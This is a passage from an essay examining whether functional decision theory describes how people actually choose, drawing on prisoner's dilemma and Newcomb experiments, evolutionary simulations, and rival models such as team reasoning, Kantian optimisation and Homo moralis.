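The theory is easier to apply when the other decisions involved are the agent's own later ones. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the reluctant gym-goer, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and takes a few dozen visits, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. If it takes 50 visits, getting fit costs her $50,000, so she has a strong reason to go today if her future choices will follow the same reasoning. A CDT agent might reach the same conclusion if going today would help her form a habit. Either way, she knows roughly how many decisions are involved, and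 she can check last month's attendance to see how often she went after resolving to.

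## Whether the theory describes how people choose

People often fail to do what a theory of rational choice recommends, so the gym-goer's attendance record probably predicts whether she will go today better than FDT's recommendation does. Economists still use such theories to predict behaviour, but the LessWrong poster who objected to FDT's treatment of voting also thought FDT's extra complexity made it much less useful for modelling what people do.

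The commenter who made the remark about looting asked where Yudkowsky or anyone else had said that FDT was supposed to model human behaviour. The commenter took it to be a theory of what people should do. The poster replied that he hadn't meant to attribute a descriptive claim to its authors. In economics, one theory often serves both as a standard of rationality and as a model of behaviour, and he was pointing out that FDT serves only as a standard. He added that he thinks it sometimes fails as a standard too.

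The commenter is right that FDT is meant as a standard for choice, so a poor fit with human behaviour wouldn't refute it. The poster's reply is also fair, because an economist who can use only one theory may reasonably prefer one that both sets a standard and predicts behaviour. But predicting behaviour well doesn't make a theory a better standard, since it could do so by reproducing people's mistakes.

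The comparison also favours standard theory unfairly. The predictions of the poster's voting model depend almost entirely on the term for the satisfaction of voting, which an economist has to estimate from how people behave. An FDT model could include the same term and predict much the same turnout. To find out how well either theory describes people, we need cases where their predictions differ.

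Some people think FDT describes how people choose. Yudkowsky said this of FDT's predecessor, based on his informal experiments in an online chat. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that human reasoning in some games follows FDT more closely than CDT.

### What "too complex" could mean

The poster's complaint could mean that FDT has too many policies to search, depends on too many unmeasured quantities, or differs too much from how people think.

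Another LessWrong commenter considers an agent who can observe the answers to six yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways. If the agent has two possible acts in each case, she has 2⁶⁴ policies to choose from, which is about 18 billion billion. The commenter says that nobody knows how to reduce this number except in very simple problems, and couldn't think of any correctly solved problem with more than three yes-or-no inputs.

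An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who plans ahead has as many plans to choose from as an FDT agent has policies. But she can consider the 64 observations one at a time, comparing two acts for each, so she has to work out only 128 expected utilities. This works because, on her theory, what she would do after one observation makes no difference to what happens after another. An FDT agent can take the same shortcut whenever that is true. When it isn't, she may still need only a slightly longer calculation. Suppose the transparent boxes come in 64 colours, and the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box of the colour she is about to see. The agent then has 128 possible observations and 2¹²⁸ policies. But each colour is a separate problem with four policies, because she can take one box or both when she sees the million, and one or both when she doesn't. She can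 solve all 64 problems by comparing 256 expected utilities.

So the number of policies is a serious obstacle only when her responses to many observations affect one another's results. Ordinary expected-utility theory faces this obstacle too. A CDT agent who has to write a program for her opponents to read can't choose the program's responses one at a time either, and a chess player who maximises expected utility has vastly more than 2⁶⁴ strategies. In any case, a descriptive model can predict a choice correctly even if the person choosing never did the calculation.

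The complaint about unmeasured quantities is more serious, because nobody knows how to measure the size of a voter's group. But a descriptive model only needs to capture how strongly someone *acts as if* other people's choices go along with hers, and we can learn that from her choices. Daley and Sadowski provide such a model in *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Its players engage in "magical thinking", their term for behaving as if one's expectations about the other player vary with one's own choice. Each player has a single parameter for how much she does this, and in principle her behaviour determines its value uniquely.

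The illustrative prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows how an experimenter might estimate something similar. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a player thinks that half of unrelated people cooperate. She should then cooperate if *q*, the probability that the other player's choice comes from the same function as hers, is above a threshold that depends on what a lone defector gets:

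| A lone defector gets | She cooperates if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 50% |

Someone who cooperates in the first game and defects in the second is acting as if *q* were between 33% and 43%. The experimenter doesn't need to know what the two players have in common.

Daley and Sadowski (2016), in *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”*, show that in prisoner's dilemmas their model is logically distinct from well-known models of altruism, dislike of inequality, and reciprocity. So a model in which people treat others' choices as linked to their own can be about as simple as one in which they enjoy voting. But the parameter in Daley and Sadowski's model measures a player's habit of thought, not whether the other player's choice really depends on hers. A voter would need to know whether others' choices depend on her own to apply FDT.

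### Cooperating only when the other choice is unknown

The best-known evidence on whether people think in this way comes from a 1992 paper by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, *Thinking through uncertainty*. Their subjects played a series of prisoner's dilemmas without learning the results. In some games they knew that the other player had defected, in some they knew that he had cooperated, and in the rest they knew nothing. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) gives the cooperation rates:

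| What the subject knew | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

*QuLBIT* (2020) reports that a lone defector got 85 points, a lone cooperator got 25, and each player got 30 if both defected. A subject who cooperated with a known defector therefore gave up only 5 points, but hardly anyone did.

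These results conflict with the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of the standard theory of expected utility. Under this principle, if you would choose the same act whichever way some uncertainty turned out, you should choose it before you know. If the same people played the same games in all three versions, at most 19% of games (3% plus 16%) involved someone who would have cooperated after learning that the other player had defected or after learning that the other player had cooperated. In at least another 18%, someone cooperated without knowing the other player's choice but would have defected after learning it, whatever it was.

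A selfish CDT agent defects in all three versions. Selfish EDT and FDT agents defect in the first two but may cooperate in the third. Once an EDT agent knows the other player's choice, her own choice is no longer evidence about his. If an FDT agent knows the other player's choice, she is responding to an input he didn't have, so her output for that input doesn't determine what he chose. When neither player knows anything about the other's choice, they have the same input, and she should cooperate if she thinks he is likely enough to reason as she does. EDT and FDT therefore fit the pattern, but CDT doesn't.

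Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people who are uncertain often fail to work through each possibility, and that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is one result. They also described some of this behaviour as "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they don't really believe they can.

A related experiment supports their explanation. As *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) recounts, Tversky and Shafir had found a similar pattern in a gamble. Most people who knew they had won a first gamble were willing to play a second, and so were most people who knew they had lost. Most of those who didn't know the result declined. The gamble involves no other player whose reasoning could resemble theirs, and accepting the second gamble is no evidence about the result of the first, so neither EDT nor FDT explains this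 behaviour. If uncertainty alone can change people's choices in a gamble, it may also account for some of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Several models reproduce the 37% without any link between the players. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* takes the average of the two informed rates, about 10%, and adds 25 percentage points for the attraction of cooperating under uncertainty, which predicts 35%. In another model, people estimate expected utility from a few imagined outcomes instead of calculating it exactly. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* questions whether the informed rates should limit the uninformed rate. The usual analysis treats a subject who expects the other player to defect the same as one who has been told that he did, although their states of mind differ. Because so many models can explain the same three percentages,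 a good fit is only weak evidence for any of them.

### Acts as signs of good news

EDT and FDT have different implications for an earlier experiment. For *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others had heard the reverse. After exercising, the students tended to keep their arms in the water for a longer or shorter time, whichever would suggest a healthy heart, though most denied doing so on purpose.

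This is much like the smoking lesion, so FDT agrees with CDT that a student should take her arm out when she would otherwise have done so. EDT can recommend holding on, at least if she doesn't notice why she is doing it. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) used a dot-tracking task to study when people deceive themselves in this way. They argue that the situation has to be vague enough for people to mistake something they are doing for something they are observing. An ideal EDT agent doesn't need this vagueness, so the students acted like EDT agents but didn't reason like them.

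In Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, students imagined that they supported one of two parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on voters who belonged to neither party. A single supporter's vote counted for the same in both stories, but those who read the first story were more willing to vote. EDT would recommend this if the students thought that other supporters would tend to do as they did. FDT would recommend it only if the other supporters' decisions depended on the same reasoning, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether the students believed that.

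### Experiments with Newcomb's problem

Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem at the end of a session of prisoner's dilemmas. Box A held 20 points and box B held either 250 points or nothing. The subjects read that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one, and that 92% of people who took only box B had found the points in it, compared with 17% of people who took both boxes. On those figures, taking only box B is worth 230 points on average and taking both is worth 62.5. Of the subjects, 65% took only box B.

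There was no such program. *When to take one box, when to take two* adds that the stakes were only about a dollar and that the subjects probably didn't deliberate for long, so they may have cared about something other than the money. FDT's recommendation also depends on how the program was supposed to work. If it imitated how a subject decides, she should take one box. If it relied only on the tendency of people who cooperate early in the session to take one box later, she should take both, because her earlier choices would be the same whatever she did now. The subjects knew too little to tell which it was.

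*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports larger experiments. Box A held $1, and box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B. Participants learned nothing about the system's accuracy. In the control groups, a random device determined what was in box B.

| | One-boxed with an AI predictor | One-boxed with a random device |
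|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Second study (601 people) | 42% to 45% | 15% |

The AI system was also fictitious. In the first study, its "prediction" was always that the participant would take one box, so everyone who did so earned $1 less than they could have. Some people in the control groups took one box even though nothing was predicting their choice, perhaps because they misunderstood the task or wanted to gamble. After subtracting their share, about 27 to 30 percentage points of the one-boxing in the second study can be attributed to the prediction.

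Naito and Shirado think that the AI predictor led people to treat their own choices as evidence of what it had predicted. They also say that this need not be irrational. But the participants' reported beliefs don't support one-boxing on either EDT or FDT. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, then:

EU(one box) = 3p

EU(two boxes) = 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

One-boxing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. In the second study, participants in the AI groups put it at 62% or 63% on average. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. An EDT agent with the average belief would therefore take both boxes, and so would an FDT agent, even if she thought the system modelled how she decides. Some participants must have given estimates above the average, but the one-boxers' estimates weren't significantly higher than the two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado conclude that one-boxers must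 differ in some other way, and suggest that they are more inclined to act as they expect themselves to act.

In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results of each. For half of them, the AI predicted two-boxing every time, so box B was always empty. The share who took one box fell, but it was still 31% in the last round. By then, participants could have noticed that box B was empty whatever they chose, and on that evidence all three theories recommend taking both boxes. Some people may have kept taking one box because they still believed in the predictor, but the average estimate of its accuracy was about 58%, which is again too low to justify that choice.

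Naito and Shirado also asked 303 people about everyday situations. In one, a job candidate has heard that a company has already decided whether to hire her, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. She must decide whether to turn down an interview at another company. Across three stories like this, participants made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing 11% of the time without a predictor, 27% of the time with an AI predictor and 37% of the time with a human expert. FDT could explain the difference between the AI and the expert if participants thought that a person was more likely to work out how they decide. However, the stories described both predictors as relying on past cases, and some participants just seemed to find a human judge more acceptable.

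These results are evidence that not everyone chooses as CDT recommends, but they don't favour FDT over EDT. The results of the cold-water experiment are closer to what EDT predicts, while the gamble and the participants' estimates of the predictor's accuracy fit neither theory. CDT still fits many people's choices, since 63% of Shafir and Tversky's uninformed players defected and most of Naito and Shirado's participants took both boxes.

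A better experiment would vary how the predictor works while keeping its accuracy the same. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a predictor that sorts people by something they don't know about themselves, such as brain volume or a gene variant, and bases its prediction on how often earlier participants in the same group took one box. If this predictor were accurate enough, an EDT agent would take one box, but an FDT agent would take both, because her brain volume doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. Participants could face either this predictor or an equally accurate one that imitates their reasoning. If they took one box about equally often with both predictors, their choices would be closer to EDT. Taking one box much more often with the predictor that imitates them would be evidence for FDT.

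### What a simulated population shows about people

Topper instead has agents with different theories compete in a simulated population. In his main simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. One third always defect, as CDT agents would, one third always cooperate, and one third follow FDT. Each agent gives off a signal of its type that is accurate 90% of the time. After 100 games, high scorers are more likely to reproduce, low scorers are more likely to die, and a few agents change type at random.

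With these payoffs, an FDT agent gains 3 by cooperating if the other player's choice changes with hers, and loses 3 if it doesn't. She therefore cooperates if she is more than 50% sure that the other player is an FDT agent who has recognised her as one too. At the start, when she sees an FDT signal, this probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so she cooperates. She defects against everyone else. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1.

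FDT agents took over the population in this simulation and in others with random payoffs. But when the signals were at most 60% accurate, cooperation was never worthwhile for FDT agents, and they did no better than the defectors. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. They also took over when defectors initially outnumbered them by about nine to one, but only if some agents changed type at random.

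The simulation shows that a tendency to cooperate with one's own kind can spread if agents can recognise one another, but not that FDT is the reason it spreads. An agent that gave the FDT signal and followed the rule "cooperate with anyone who gives the FDT signal" would do just as well in the main simulation without any of FDT's reasoning. The result also depends on there being no impostors. In a population of FDT agents, a defector that gave the FDT signal as reliably as they did would average 9.4 per game (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4), while the FDT agents would get 6.7 from one another. Impostors would spread until FDT agents no longer had reason to trust the signal.

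Topper argues that people are partly transparent to each other. Poker players study each other's faces, and some biologists think that human intelligence evolved partly because people needed to tell lies and detect them. This makes the signals plausible, but the simulation contains no data on how accurately people recognise cooperators or why those cooperators cooperate.

Topper's most direct claim about human reasoning is that the thought "if I think of this, they will too" sums up FDT. The thought arises in a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so you should pick 33. But if they realise this too, you should pick 22, and so on down to 0. When a Danish newspaper ran this game with 19,196 readers, the winning number was 21.6.

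But a CDT agent can have the same thought, because she can treat her own reasoning as a clue to what others will think without supposing that her choice affects theirs. In Topper's simulation, CDT agents do worse because they ignore one another when they estimate the average, a restriction he admits is rather shallow. In a population with equal numbers of random, CDT and FDT agents, he calculates that CDT agents pick 23.7 and FDT agents pick 21.1, which is two thirds of the average. If the CDT agents could also predict one another, both groups would pick 20 and FDT would lose its advantage.

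### Simpler accounts of the same cooperation

Social scientists have other explanations for why people cooperate in one-off dilemmas. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) argues that people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond as they do. This is close to EDT, since a person takes her own choice as a sign of what others will choose. The paper also notes that few experiments have tested the explanations against each other.

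In theories of team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden helped develop, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She finds the combination of choices best for the group and does her part. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6, compared with 5 if only one defects and 2 if both do, so she cooperates. She has to see the two of them as a team and expect the other player to do the same, but she doesn't need to think that his choice depends on hers.

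In the economist John Roemer's theory of Kantian optimisation, a player asks what she would like everyone to do. Suppose two neighbours fish in the same pond, and each catches 12 fish an hour, minus one for every hour the two of them fish in total. If each picks the best reply to the other, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 fish. A Kantian instead asks whether she would gain if both of them fished 10% more or 10% less. She is satisfied only when each fishes for 3 hours and catches 18. FDT agents who knew that they reasoned alike would also settle on 3 hours. But a Kantian doesn't ask how likely her neighbour's choice is to change with hers, so the theory has no equivalent of *q* to measure.

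Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *Homo moralis* keeps the ordinary way of reasoning about consequences and changes the player's values. She gives some weight, κ, to the payoff she would get if the other player did the same as her:

U = (1 − κ) × (her actual payoff) + κ × (her payoff if both chose as she does)

A person whose κ is 0 is selfish, while one whose κ is 1 always does what she would want both players to do. Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours a value of κ equal to how much more likely people are to meet others of their own type than by chance. The same tendency to interact with one's own type helps the FDT agents in Topper's simulation, whose signals let them cooperate mainly with one another.

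*Homo moralis* is close to FDT in the illustrative game, in which a lone defector gets 5. A *Homo moralis* player who expects the other player to cooperate with probability *b* cooperates when 3κ > 1 + (1 − κ)*b*. The condition for an FDT agent is the same, with *q* in place of κ. When *b* is one half, the threshold for both κ and *q* is 3/7. If a player doesn't know what the other has done, an observer couldn't tell whether she cares about doing what she would want both players to do, or cares only about her own winnings and thinks the other player's choice is linked to hers.

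They behave differently once she learns what he did:

| | She learns that he cooperated | She learns that he defected |
|---|---|---|
| Team reasoner who still sees them as a team | Cooperates | Depends on whether she still sees them as a team |
| Kantian who requires the other to be one too | Cooperates | Defects |
| *Homo moralis* | Cooperates if κ is above 1/2 | Cooperates if κ is above 1/3 |
| Selfish FDT agent | Defects | Defects |

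Shafir and Tversky's results are hard for the first three to explain. Cooperation fell from 37% to 16% when subjects knew that the other player had cooperated, although that knowledge should reassure a team reasoner or a Kantian. *Homo moralis* can't explain why someone would cooperate only when she doesn't know the other player's choice, because her expected utility is then a weighted average of her utilities in the two cases where she does know. If she would defect in both, she should also defect before she knows. The same is true of someone who enjoys cooperating or cares about the other player's winnings, as long as she treats his choice as independent of hers.

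This result is the best evidence for a model in which people link the other player's choice to their own. However, it comes from one set of experiments, and not knowing the other player's choice may have affected participants in other ways. Team reasoning can also account for the result if people think as a team only while both choices are open, but its proponents then have to explain why people would stop thinking as a team when they learn that the other player has cooperated.

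### How closely human choices are linked

People may act as if their choices are linked even when the link is very weak. Wei Dai, whose 2009 post was one of the starting points for FDT, now suspects there is very little "logical correlation" between people. If so, people who followed a logical decision theory would make nearly the same choices as people who followed CDT. Dai says he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and mostly relies on standard game theory and common-sense ethics instead.

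His reason is that people don't follow any decision theory cleanly. Two donors who seem to face the same choice may differ in how much risk they tolerate, how they feel about spending money, what they believe about ethics and how far they trust other people, and any of these could affect what they do. Wei Dai suspects that if someone worked out the mathematics, the group whose choices correlate with a typical human decision would be tiny, and might contain little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. Another commenter thought a version of FDT that allowed for degrees of similarity should give the results people intuitively expect.

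Allowing for degrees doesn't settle the matter, because the link between players might be very weak. Suppose *q* is 5% and half of unrelated players cooperate. In the illustrative game, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 2.9, so an FDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, with a prize of $1,000,000, cooperating is worth $525,000 and defecting $476,000, so the FDT agent cooperates, as she would for any *q* above 0.1%. With a weak link, FDT therefore gives the same advice as CDT in most ordinary dilemmas, but not when a player gives up very little by cooperating compared with what both could gain.

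If Wei Dai is right, the people who cooperated with strangers in Shafir and Tversky's experiment weren't applying FDT correctly, even if their choices resembled its recommendations. Some may have overestimated how similar the other player was to them, and others may have cooperated for a different reason. So the same low value of *q* would bring FDT's advice closer to CDT's and make FDT a worse description of people who cooperate.

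Wei Dai expects the links to be stronger between powerful artificial agents, which could adopt simpler decision theories and simulate one another. But he was writing about people who happen to reason alike, and FDT also applies when one person predicts another. An employer or an old friend may foresee what someone will do without sharing her tastes or her ethics. How much this matters depends on how well they can predict her, and she will probably overestimate how transparent she is. Psychologists have found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people think their disgust is more obvious than it is.
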